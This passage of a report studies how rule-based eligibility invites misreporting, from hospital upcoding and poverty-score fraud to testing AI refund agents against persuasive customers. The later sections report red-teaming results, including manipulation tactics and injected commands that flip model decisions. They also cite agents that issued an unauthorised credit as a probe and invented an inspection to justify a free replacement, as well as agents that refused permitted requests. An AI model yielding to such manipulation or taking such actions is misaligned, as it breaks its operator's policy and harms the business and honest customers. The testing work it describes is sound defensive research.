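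The most recent of the large hospital studies, *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, faces the same ambiguity. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) analysed about 38 million stays in five US states, covering all types of insurance. They built a model of how hospitals coded in 2011. It predicted whether a stay would be coded at the top severity level from the patient's age, sex, race, insurer and earlier health, the length of the stay, and the hospital. They applied this model to later patients, and built a new one for 2016, after the coding system changed. If coding habits had stayed the same, top-severity stays would have risen by 13% by 2019, from 17.2 to 19.4 per 1,000 residents. They actually rose by 41%, to 24.2, while the average stay remained at 4.9 days.

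About two-thirds of the growth is therefore unexplained. Crespin and colleagues link it to $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019 and treat it as an upper bound on the increase in upcoding. They count some accurate coding as upcoding, so the upper bound on false coding must be lower. For example, one code for a specific type of acute heart failure appeared on 2.7% of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019, but this rise may reflect accurate coding, because official guidance in 2017 told hospitals how to record the type. Crespin and colleagues also cite an estimate that fraudulent upcoding cost Medicare's hospital insurance about $650 million a year. That would make fraud a small part of the total, though the estimate covers only what Medicare's error checks detected.

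The upper bound isn't completely firm either. The model's measure of earlier health is built from diagnosis codes, so if hospitals also began listing more old conditions, the model would wrongly attribute some of the change in coding to sicker patients. The study also measures growth since 2011, so it leaves out any false coding that was already routine by then.

### AI tools that write the notes

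Hospitals and doctors now use AI for both parts of the front end's job. AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note, and other tools propose the billing codes. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using such tools rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO considers the effect on health spending uncertain and found few independent studies of accuracy.

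The best evidence on billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared how billing changed for 698 doctors who took up an AI scribe and 867 who didn't, across 1.2 million visits. The study measured billing in relative value units, the points that determine a US doctor's fee. Doctors with a scribe billed 0.04 more points per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so only part of the weekly gain can come from coding.

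The increase is small but real, and it comes from a single institution where doctors chose whether to use the tool. Holmgren and colleagues can't tell whether it reflects more care, fuller coding or upcoding. Insurers did not deny a larger share of these doctors' claims, but that is weak reassurance, because an insurer that checks a claim against the note is checking it against text the scribe drafted.

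Larger increases appear in studies that are worse at isolating the cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for existing ones. But the study has no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a visit's level changed in 2021.

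HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that Blue Health Intelligence attributes $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' AI-enabled coding. Blue Health Intelligence analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents insurers. Most of the increase for hospital stays came from a tenth of the hospitals. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that the share of eligible admissions coded as complex at those hospitals rose from about 47% to almost 60%. However, BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* connects the trend to AI through vendors' announcements and hospitals' survey answers. This evidence shows that AI use and complex coding rose together, which is far from showing that AI caused the increase.

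BCBSA's most specific example is a large rise in diagnoses of anaemia caused by heavy bleeding among women giving birth in hospital. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts the added cost at $22 million in one year, and many of the women had no record of the expected treatment, such as a blood transfusion. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls claims that AI has raised coding intensity unsubstantiated, and points to causes such as an ageing population. Ageing is a poor explanation for a rise in anaemia among women giving birth. But a missing transfusion doesn't prove a false diagnosis, since a mild case may not need one, and somebody would have to read the charts and blood tests to know whether the diagnoses were correct.

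Even the charts are less reliable evidence when software writes them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. For some telephone consultations, the scribe recorded what the patient said as findings from a physical examination. A longer note can therefore support a higher code without being more accurate, even if nobody meant to deceive. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use national Medicare claims to study how scribes affect coding and spending, which should give better evidence than data from any one hospital.

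### How payers have responded

The oldest response to upcoding is to cut everyone's payment. After the 1988 change, Medicare reduced all its hospital weights by 1.22%, which saved $1.13 billion a year. That was more than the upcoding had cost, but as Dafny observes, the cut also reduced payments to hospitals that hadn't upcoded and so had gained nothing.

Medicare Advantage has the same problem. In 2010 the government began reducing every private plan's risk scores, by 3.41% at first and by 5.91% from 2018. At the later rate, a plan that inflates its scores by 16% still receives about 9% too much, and a plan that codes exactly like traditional Medicare receives about 6% too little. The reduction also doesn't discourage plans from adding doubtful diagnoses, because each one still raises the payment.

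Some insurers now reduce individual claims automatically. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began lowering many claims for the two most complex levels of visit by one level, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This may wrongly favor doctors whose AI scribes produce ample documentation over doctors who write short, truthful notes. Dai and colleagues warn of an "arms race" in which doctors who adopt the tools late miss the early gains and then face the lower rates. They want insurers to publish their criteria for lowering claims and allow appeals. They also suggest random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note.

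Such an audit would catch a scribe that recorded an examination that never happened. It would miss a lie told in the conversation itself, as would a comparison of the airline's conversations with their labels.

### From hospitals to customers

The medical evidence applies best where a large notch depends on a fact that nobody can check later, as with German birth weights and the airline's "illness" label. In both cases, the totals can reveal a problem even when no single file looks wrong. The warning about fuller coding also applies. If illness claims rise by a fifth after a company replaces its form with a chatbot, some of the new claims may come from sick people who never found the right box on the form.

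The effect may not be as large among customers as among hospitals. A hospital files thousands of cases, employs people who know the codes, and finds out which claims succeed, whereas most customers file one case and may never have seen the list of categories. In Germany, knowledge of the birth-weight cut-offs seems to have mattered. Misrecording was heavy at round numbers such as 1,000 and 1,500 grams and almost absent at 875, which Jürges and Köberlein think may be the hardest cut-off to remember. It was also generally more common in counties with a specialist centre for premature babies. The yearly number of misrecorded cases rose from 562 in 2003 to 2,012 in 2010, though some of the early growth came from hospitals that hadn't yet joined the new system.

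Customers also have less control over the label than hospitals do. A hospital's own coders, and increasingly its software, assign the codes that determine its payment, whereas the airline runs its own front end and can decide what to ask and what to accept. But a hospital that cheats risks audits, fines and employees who report it, and the midwife who writes down the wrong weight doesn't keep the €13,500. A customer keeps the whole $400 and usually risks little more than a refusal. These differences make the 6% and 16% from Medicare unreliable as forecasts for refunds.

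Some services have repeat players who are easy to overlook. A pet owner may file an insurance claim once a year, but the vet who writes the invoice may see insured animals every day, which makes the vet more like a hospital than a customer. Travel agents and firms that file claims for a fee are in a similar position. One-time customers can also learn from other people's experience, as happened with the poverty scores that some governments use to allocate benefits.

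## What happens when applicants learn an eligibility rule

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began giving families a poverty score from 0 to 100, and families below a cut-off could get subsidised health insurance. In 1997 the central government explained the formula to local officials. From 1998 a suspiciously large number of families scored just low enough to qualify. As with German birth weights, the scores were calculated correctly from false inputs. But the Colombian records also give good evidence that the inputs were often falsified by the officials who ran the interviews rather than by the families who applied.

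### A poverty score with a cut-off at 47

Governments that lack reliable income records often use a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from things easier to observe, such as its floor, toilet and appliances. In Colombia's version, SISBEN, interviewers asked roughly two dozen questions about housing, utilities, education and the members of the household. A computer program added up points for the answers, and a lower total meant greater poverty. An urban family with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for other help such as food for the elderly.

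*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. As a safeguard, the central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program. But each municipality chose when to interview people and processed the answers itself, so municipal staff acted as the front end and the program as the back end.

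Changing two answers could make a family eligible. Suppose a family scores 52 and has a tiled floor and a toilet connected to a sewer. In the list of weights that Camacho and Conover reprint, a tiled floor is worth 5.87 points and a cement floor 3.70, while the toilet is worth 6.83 and a latrine 2.45. If someone records a cement floor and a latrine instead, the score falls to about 45 and the family qualifies.

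At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews surged around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared in the scores at the cutoff of 47, with many more people just below it than just above. The break grew over the following years.

### Correct sums on altered answers

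Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the scores on file, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47. So most of the cheating took place before the program ran, when someone changed or invented the answers.

Manipulation was cruder in a few municipalities. The formula almost never produces a whole number, yet four municipalities in one state recorded whole-number scores, all below 47. Most of the implausible scores of exactly zero came from eight municipalities, where 14,354 families scored zero.

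To find invented answers, Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four parts of the questionnaire matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months with the highest share of such matches, which gave them about 415,000 people. Of these, 91% had interview dates after 1997, and 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. Some of the matches may be coincidences, but those in one municipality can't be. It recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of the records had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

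### Other explanations for the break

A break at a cut-off can have causes other than cheating, and Camacho and Conover tested several. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers to see whether it naturally produces a lot of scores just under 47, and found no break in the resulting scores. A recession in 1999 might also have made more families poor, so they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score. They found no break in those scores either.

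Within municipalities, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, which suggests that municipalities had not become better at finding poor families. The municipalities that held interviews in later years were not significantly poorer, so the timing of interviews probably doesn't explain the lower scores either. A recession or better targeting would lower scores in general, but neither would produce a break at one particular number soon after officials learned that the number mattered.

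Families may have lied too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children. But families in different neighbourhoods could hardly have coordinated 45,000 nearly identical interviews, and a supervisor would have noticed if they had. Applicants also had to show documents such as identity cards, and interviewers could see the walls and floors for themselves.

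Election results also suggest that officials were involved. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. At other times, how close that election had been made no difference. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post later. The relationship is modest, with one standard deviation more competition going with a break 0.18 standard deviations larger. The pattern fits the account that officials traded low scores for votes, but the identical files are stronger evidence.

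Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. Many of these people may have been in need. Income at the cut-off was only about $49 a month per family member, and a family with 48 points was hardly richer than one with 47. But the money spent on them could not go to poorer families, and political connections may have mattered more than need in deciding whose scores were altered.

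Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Individuals still manipulated the new system, according to a 2008 study that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Hidden cars and imaginary toilets in Mexico

In Mexico, the applicants themselves gave the false answers. The Oportunidades programme paid poor families if their children went to school and the family attended health clinics. *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres* (Martinelli, 2009) describes how families in cities applied in 2002. They answered questions about their household at a registration desk, and a formula produced a first decision. In the following weeks, a visitor went to the homes of applicants who had passed and checked their answers before the final decision.

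*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compares what applicants said at the desk with what the visitors found. Blattman's *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of* reproduces the paper's figures, which come from more than 100,000 applicants.

| Item | Owners who denied having it | Item | Non-owners who claimed to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
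| Satellite TV | 74% | Tap water | 32% |
| Phone | 73% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Concrete floor | 25% |

The 83% is probably higher than the share of car owners who lied among all applicants. Visitors only went to homes that had passed the first stage, and applicants who admitted to owning a car were less likely to pass. The figure for toilets is biased in the opposite direction, because people who falsely claimed to have one were more likely to fail before any visit.

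Some of the wrong answers were honest. A reader of Blattman's blog pointed out that people might say they "have" a toilet when they share one. Silverio Murillo describes a survey in which husbands and wives in the same Mexican programme, under its earlier name, answered separately about 18 possessions. In 21.5% of couples, they disagreed about whether they had a refrigerator. But few people are confused about whether they own a car, and Martinelli and Parker found that when benefits were larger, people hid possessions more often and falsely claimed to own them less often. The payments mattered to these families, averaging about $30 a month, or roughly 30% of what a typical recipient spent, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*.

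Martinelli and Parker attribute the false reports of having a toilet to embarrassment, which they estimate is greater for goods that more households own. Martinelli points out that these false reports do more lasting harm than hiding a car. The home visitor can correct the record when a family hides a car, but a family that falsely reports a toilet may fail the first test and never get a visit. A refund service could lose valid claims in the same way. Someone who cancels a trip because of a psychiatric crisis may prefer to tell the chatbot that their plans changed, and so get no refund.

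### The Indonesian television experiment

Applicants can also respond to a rule by changing what they own. When England and Scotland taxed windows, people boarded them up. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested for a similar response to Indonesia's 2015 census of 25 million households, which the government used to decide who would get benefits. In randomly chosen provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms it had. The researchers also randomised a second pair of questions, about SIM cards and toilets. The government kept its formula secret and didn't use the new answers, but households had good reason to think it would.

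About six months later, a separate national survey included the same items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one, even though this survey had no link to benefits. Television sales had not fallen, but they would have had to fall by 61% in those provinces for the reported drop to be real. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96% of the drop was a change in what people reported. A year later, that difference had disappeared too.

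The other questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. Televisions may have been different because a lie about them was more valuable and easier to get away with. The researchers reconstructed the formula and found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Interviewers could usually see the rooms and the toilet, but a family could hide the television under a tarpaulin.

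The "lack of" distortion in the title refers to purchases. The experiment doesn't measure how many people lied in the census, which is probably what a benefits office would most want to know. It also tested a secret formula with 34 housing characteristics and assets, and Banerjee and colleagues note that a simple rule may distort behaviour more, such as the one the charity GiveDirectly used in its early programmes, which selected households by whether they had a thatched roof. An airline's refund categories are more like GiveDirectly's rule than the Indonesian formula. Even so, customers will probably rarely change their circumstances to fit a category if they can simply claim to fit it.

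### Medical triage and disability forms

Online medical triage is more like the airline's chatbot, because patients describe their problem in writing and their wording may affect how soon they see a doctor. For *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) spent about 600 hours observing three general practices in England. At one of them, a triage doctor could handle more than 300 patient requests in a day, which leaves little time to question any patient's account.

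The evidence that patients adapt their wording is anecdotal. In *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions* (2026), an interview study, practitioners noted that patients could exaggerate their symptoms to get an earlier appointment, and some patients described choosing words for that purpose. One patient said she had to "kind of bend it" to make the form work, and that saying she was having a hard time seemed to get her a doctor's appointment. She may well have been having a hard time, in which case she hadn't gamed the form and had only learned which true statement worked. Practitioners also worried about patients who write too little and then wait too long.

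In 2017, health authorities in London abandoned a planned pilot of Babylon's symptom-checking chatbot, at least partly because of fears that patients would game it. Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients 'gaming' system* reports that focus groups had warned that some people would game the chatbot to get an appointment. The groups also suggested that patients would mainly use it to see a doctor faster, so it was unlikely to reduce demand. These were predictions, and nobody had measured how often patients gamed the chatbot.

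Disability benefit forms present a similar difficulty, because they ask how a condition limits daily life, and much depends on the claimant's description. Suppose a woman with arthritis writes that she can cook a meal. An adviser asks how often she manages it, and she adds that she can do it twice a week and has to rest for an hour afterwards. Her claim is now stronger and more accurate. If she instead adds, at the adviser's suggestion, that she drops hot pans, which has never happened, she is misreporting her condition. An official who sees only the finished form may be unable to tell which kind of help she had.

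### Intermediaries who handle many cases

Knowing a rule in detail is more useful to someone who handles many cases. A Colombian family would have had to learn the points for two dozen answers to use the formula once, while a municipal official could learn them and use them on thousands of files. Claims firms and advisers have the same advantage. Most may use this knowledge honestly, as the adviser does with her question about cooking, but a dishonest one can do far more damage than a dishonest applicant.

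AI tools could give one-time applicants some of the same knowledge. Simulations by Xie and colleagues suggest this, but they can't show how many real applicants ask for such advice or follow it. If many customers consult the same assistant, it could act as an intermediary for all of them, and one successful way of describing a case could spread to thousands of claims.

Colombia's officials also controlled the records, which a travel agent or a chatbot normally can't do. A travel agent can send the airline a false reason for cancelling, but can't edit the airline's own entry for the booking. The Colombian figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a travel agent could cheat. They are more relevant to a service whose own staff or partners enter facts on the customer's behalf.

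### The conditions that made manipulation common

Colombia provides the best evidence that knowing the rule matters, because the break appeared so soon after the formula's release. Knowing the exact formula let officials aim just below the line. But people don't need the exact rule to lie. Mexican applicants probably didn't know theirs, since governments almost always keep such formulas secret, yet most of the car owners who got a visit had denied owning one. They only had to guess that a car would count against them. Most customers can guess that "illness" is a better reason for a refund than "change of plans", so hiding the refund rules would probably protect the airline less than hiding the formula protects a poverty score.

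The size of the gain mattered too. In Colombia, health insurance depended entirely on whether a family's score was above or below 47, so crossing that line brought a large gain. In Mexico, applicants hid possessions more when the benefits were larger. In Indonesia, people misreported only the item they gained most by lying about, but that item was also easy to hide, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

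The checks in Colombia and Mexico had different weaknesses. Colombian municipalities supervised the interviews and processed the results, so the people best placed to notice false answers were sometimes producing them. Mexico checked answers independently with a home visit, but applicants first answered at a desk, where nobody could see their home, and many lied. They may have hoped that the visitor would miss a car they hadn't reported. Or they may not have known about the visit, and a check that applicants don't expect will catch lies without deterring them.

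The evidence on intermediaries is narrower, coming mainly from Colombia and from hospitals that code their own patients. In both cases, the intermediary also kept the record. The Mexican applicants lied in large numbers without such help, so widespread misreporting does not require intermediaries, but they can make it much larger and more precise. The invented airline already has a rule that customers can guess, a $400 notch and no checks on illness, so customers could game it even if they all wrote their own messages.

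## Testing the front end against persuasive customers

The invented airline's monthly bill was calculated as if the front end interpreted every customer correctly. A real front end will sometimes make mistakes, and a persuasive customer may then get the $400 without lying. An airline can measure this before launch by sending the front end the same facts in different words and counting how often the category changes.

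Such a test doesn't detect lying, since a front end that files an invented flu under "illness" has read the message correctly.

### A paired test, step by step

The airline has to know the correct category for each test case, so it should settle the facts before anyone writes a message.

1. Write a fact sheet for each case, such as "no symptoms, tired after a long week, wants to skip a conference". Two people who know the refund rules choose the category separately, and set the case aside if they disagree. Include customers who deserve the refund as well as customers who don't.
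2. Turn each fact sheet into a plain message and a persuasive one. The persuasive message can change the tone, order and emphasis, or argue for a category, but it can't add, drop or alter a fact.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the fact sheet which category the persuasive message supports. If they choose a different one, compare the message with the fact sheet line by line, and discard it if a fact has changed.
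4. Send each plain message several times without changing it. The share of answers that change anyway is the noise.
5. Send the persuasive messages to the same version of the model, with the same settings. Count moves towards the favourable category and moves away from it separately.

Testers who skip the check on the facts can badly overstate the problem. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the text of 1,332 decision tasks to mislead Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a choice, a probability or a score instead of prose. A front end does much the same job when it assigns a category. At least one alteration led Jev to a wrong answer in 69.7% of the tasks it had originally got right. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted only alterations from which two other language models could still work out the correct answer. This lower figure may be slightly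 too low, because it excludes wording that fools all three models.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on their own attacks on Jev and kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered versions. They kept only 43% of the versions that added background information. The same problem can easily arise in a refund test. If the writer of a persuasive message adds that a doctor advised rest, that is a new fact, and a front end that changes the category may be right to do so.

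The noise can be very small. When Hu and colleagues repeated their unaltered questions, Jev answered wrongly in 4 of 2,388 calls, or 0.17%. They also sent each altered version three times and used the majority answer, so that one stray answer couldn't count as a success.

### An example with 500 pairs

An auditor at the airline writes 250 cases in which the customer is ill and 250 in which the customer's plans have changed. The front end files all 500 plain messages correctly. The auditor sends each one twice more, then sends the persuasive versions once.

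| | Plain messages, repeated | Persuasive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 500 |
| Moved to "illness" | 8 (0.8%) | 60 (12%) |
| Moved away from "illness" | 7 (0.7%) | 10 (2%) |
| Unchanged | 985 (98.5%) | 430 (86%) |

The flip rate, the share of correct decisions that persuasive wording changes, is 14%. Repeating the test without persuasive wording changes 1.5% of correct decisions, so noise accounts for only a small part of the flip rate.

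The net effect is 12% − 2%, or 10 percentage points in the customer's favour. To find the margin of error, the auditor scores each pair +1 if it moved towards the refund, −1 if it moved away and 0 if it stayed put. If u is the share that moved up, d the share that moved down and n the number of pairs, the average score is u − d and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √[(u + d − (u − d)²) / n]

With these numbers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √[(0.14 − 0.01) / 500], or about 3.2 points, so the true net effect is probably between 6.8 and 13.2 points. The repeats moved almost equally in both directions, with a net effect of 0.1 points, so noise can't explain a result this large.

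The net figure depends on the mix of cases, because only a customer whose plans have changed can move up to "illness". Of the 250 such customers, 60 (24%) moved up. If 1,000 of the airline's honest healthy customers began writing this way, about 240 of them would get refunds, at a cost of $96,000 a month. An auditor who reported only the net effect would also hide the 10 downward moves, in which 4% of the ill customers lost money the airline owed them.

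The margin also holds only if the 500 cases are independent. If the auditor wrote only 50 stories and changed the names and dates to get ten cases from each, a front end that misread one story would probably misread all ten versions. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had this problem in its test of shopping assistants, which used nine versions of each of 17 stories. The margin for a single model was 7 to 8 points either way when calculated as if the versions were independent, but about 18 points when they were grouped by story. An auditor with a limited budget should write more stories instead of more versions of each one.

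### How much wording alone can change

The paired test needs strong persuasive messages, because some kinds of wording work far better than others. Hu and colleagues attacked Jev on 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including customer support and content moderation. Overall, the attacks changed 46.3% of the decisions that Jev had got right. Reordering the options changed 2.4%, paraphrasing a sentence 8.0% and swapping in synonyms 9.1%.

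Arguments were much more effective. Adding a third party's opinion about the answer changed 57.5% of correct decisions, a plausible but invalid argument changed 77.2%, and an injected command changed 92.0%. An airline that varied only the vocabulary and politeness of its test messages would miss most of the weakness. If it looked only for commands, it would also miss invalid arguments that don't contain one.

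These rates are for a determined attacker who could make many attempts on the same question and see Jev's probabilities after each one. In a sample of 465 attacks, the first attempt changed 13.1% of decisions and the full set of attempts changed 43.2%. The first figure better describes a customer who cancels one flight. A firm that files claims for a fee could learn from many attempts, though it would normally see only whether each claim succeeded.

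Successful wording also carries over to other models. Hu and colleagues sent eight freely available decision models the same versions they had developed against Jev, and changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions. An airline that switches models can't assume that old tricks will stop working.

Most of the benchmark's reference answers were originally Jev's own stable answers, which is a weakness. Three language model agents that hadn't seen those answers agreed with 98.8% of them, so this probably has little effect on the totals. An auditor who starts from fact sheets avoids the problem.

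### Customers who keep talking

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested language models with 100 manipulative messages across ten areas of customer service. Each model wrote only one reply to a message, so the test doesn't show what happens when a customer responds to a refusal, as real customers can. The models also had no tools, so they could promise a refund but not pay one. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

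The messages succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk, and between 2% and 6% in healthcare, housing and second-hand sales. After adjusting for the service area and the scoring model, Zhang estimated the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are out of date. The high airline rate is a reason to test refunds carefully, but each area had only about ten messages, so the rate may reflect those particular messages more than anything about airlines. The test also didn't include plain versions of the same requests, so it can't show how many would have succeeded without manipulation.

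Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) did include that comparison in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They started from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays an agent with a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders. The customers in τ-bench don't scheme. Nakash and colleagues built CRAFT, a system whose simulated customers know the policy and plan what to claim, what to leave out and when to insist. They tested CRAFT on 20 airline requests that the policy forbids, running four conversations for each.

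When GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent, scheming customers got the agent to take the forbidden action in 70.0% of conversations (56 of 80). Customers who simply asked succeeded in 42.5% (34 of 80). So the agent often broke the rules without any persuasion, and scheming raised the success rate by 27.5 percentage points. Removing the component that studied the policy lowered the scheming customers' success rate to 55.0%, which suggests that knowing the rules helps, although the difference is only 12 conversations. CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o only 2.5% of the time on 30 shopping requests that tested whether the agent verified the customer's identity first.

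All five models in that study date from 2024. Their results differed widely, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-70B, gave in to GPT-4o's scheming customers in 80.0% of airline conversations. The most useful result today is the comparison with customers who weren't scheming, because a tester who measured only the scheming ones would have blamed persuasion for failures that also happened without it.

TACT-Bench is more recent and much larger, with 2,852 shopping tasks. The simulated customer doesn't know the policy but adapts to what the assistant says and keeps trying after a refusal. Each manipulative task has at least one honest counterpart. In one pair, the manipulative customer wants a return refunded as new store credit sent to an outside email address, and the honest customer wants the refund put on a gift card already on the account. The honest tasks let testers check whether a model that resists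 manipulation also turns away customers with valid requests.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested six models. All are from late 2025 or 2026 except GPT-OSS-120B, which is slightly older. The table gives results for the basic set of 153 manipulative tasks.

| Model | Total failures | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Permitted request left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.1% |
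| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 23.5% |

The assistant took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of conversations, and this is the figure to use for gaming. The average total failure rate is higher, at 39.3%, because the simulated customer asks for something the policy allows after the manipulation fails, and the benchmark also records a failure if the assistant doesn't provide it. Those failures matter too, because a customer who argued first may still have a valid request, but they don't give anyone an undeserved refund.

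Prescribed manipulation tactics raised the average total by about 19 points (7 to 32 when versions of the same story are counted together), compared with the same simulated customers pursuing the same goals without them. A commanding tone raised Mistral Large 3's total by 6.5 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.3, so an airline should test the model it plans to use.

Failures also became more common when the customer first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. The average total rose by 17 points, to 56.3%. To check whether the policy simply had less influence in a longer conversation, Hashemi Rad and colleagues sent two of the models the full policy again before the manipulation began. About 89% of conversations ended the same way with and without the reminder, and the rest split almost evenly. A test should therefore include some conversations that begin with an ordinary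 request, even if the airline cares only about refunds.

A model asked to simulate a manipulative customer may refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in eight of the basic conversations, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues left those eight out of the scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same customers, the assistant failed all eight conversations. Testers who discard refusals without counting them may therefore be discarding the hardest cases.

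### Which failures a rule engine would stop

In τ-bench and TACT-Bench, the language model has to apply the policy itself, and the tools often carry out requests that the policy forbids. In one TACT-Bench conversation, a customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a store credit. DeepSeek-V3.2 found no approval on the account, issued the $129.99 credit anyway to see whether the system would reject it, and took the successful transaction as evidence that the approval existed. A back end that required an approval record would have blocked the credit.

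That protection doesn't cover every lie a customer could tell under the airline rules in τ-bench. Nakash and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't let them cancel. The customer might claim to have bought insurance or say that the airline cancelled the flight. A back end that reads both facts from the booking would reject either lie. But the customer might give a medical reason rather than admit to a change of plans. No company record contradicts that claim, so if the booking includes insurance that covers medical reasons, the back end applies the rule correctly and cancels the ticket.

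That cancellation can count as a failure only if the test's author decided the customer's true reason in advance. Even then, the front end may have made no mistake, so the auditor should record the cancellation as a successful misreport and leave it out of the flip rate. An airline can't estimate how much a rule engine would save from a single success rate that mixes these cases with invented insurance.

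TACT-Bench gives a rough estimate of how much fixed checks help. Hashemi Rad and colleagues repeated the test with such checks on every action that would change an account or order. The checks could use the database and the results of earlier lookups, but not the conversation. They cut forbidden or unauthorised actions by about half, from 17.3% to 8.4%. In a separate trial, they blocked 21 of 23 forbidden actions. The two they missed depended on information that appeared only in the conversation, such as a customer's remark that she had lost access to the email account where the assistant was about to send a password link. These results come from one shop's rules, and the proportion blocked could be quite different for refunds that depend on illness.

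Some failures could belong to either group, depending on how the company builds the back end. In another conversation, a customer with a damaged $1,899 sofa spoke as if the required inspection had already happened. Mistral Large 3 shipped a free replacement and gave as its reason that a technician had found the sofa to be a total loss, although no technician had visited. A back end that checked for an inspection report would have stopped this, but one that accepted any valid reason from the front end would have shipped the sofa, and the order would have looked properly documented.

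An airline can sort its failures by taking the values that the front end produced in each failed conversation and running them through the back end. If the back end refuses the payment, the customer fooled the model but got no money. If it pays, the auditor should find out which value was false and where it came from. If the company's own database could have supplied the correct value, the fault lies in the connection between the two programs, and a better language model would not fix it. If the value could only have come from the customer, the auditor should check whether the front end misread what the customer wrote or accurately recorded a lie, because a better front end could fix only a misreading.

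### Policies with more than one defensible answer

The paired test assumes that each case has one correct category, but real policies often allow two. Amazon's return policy, for example, accepts items in "unused condition", and reasonable people can disagree about whether switching a speaker on once counts as using it.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) pairs each of 40 return requests, built around unclear passages in that policy, with ten simulated customers of different personalities, for a total of 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B each handled every scenario. Possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially, so the policy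 itself causes much of the disagreement.

The models were also inconsistent between runs. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran some scenarios three times, two runs of the same scenario agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% of the time for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, whose messages differed between runs, but it still shows how badly unclear rules could damage a paired test. If identical cases came out differently 30% of the time, a flip rate of 14% would not be evidence of persuasion, although a strong tendency for the flips to favour the refund still could be.

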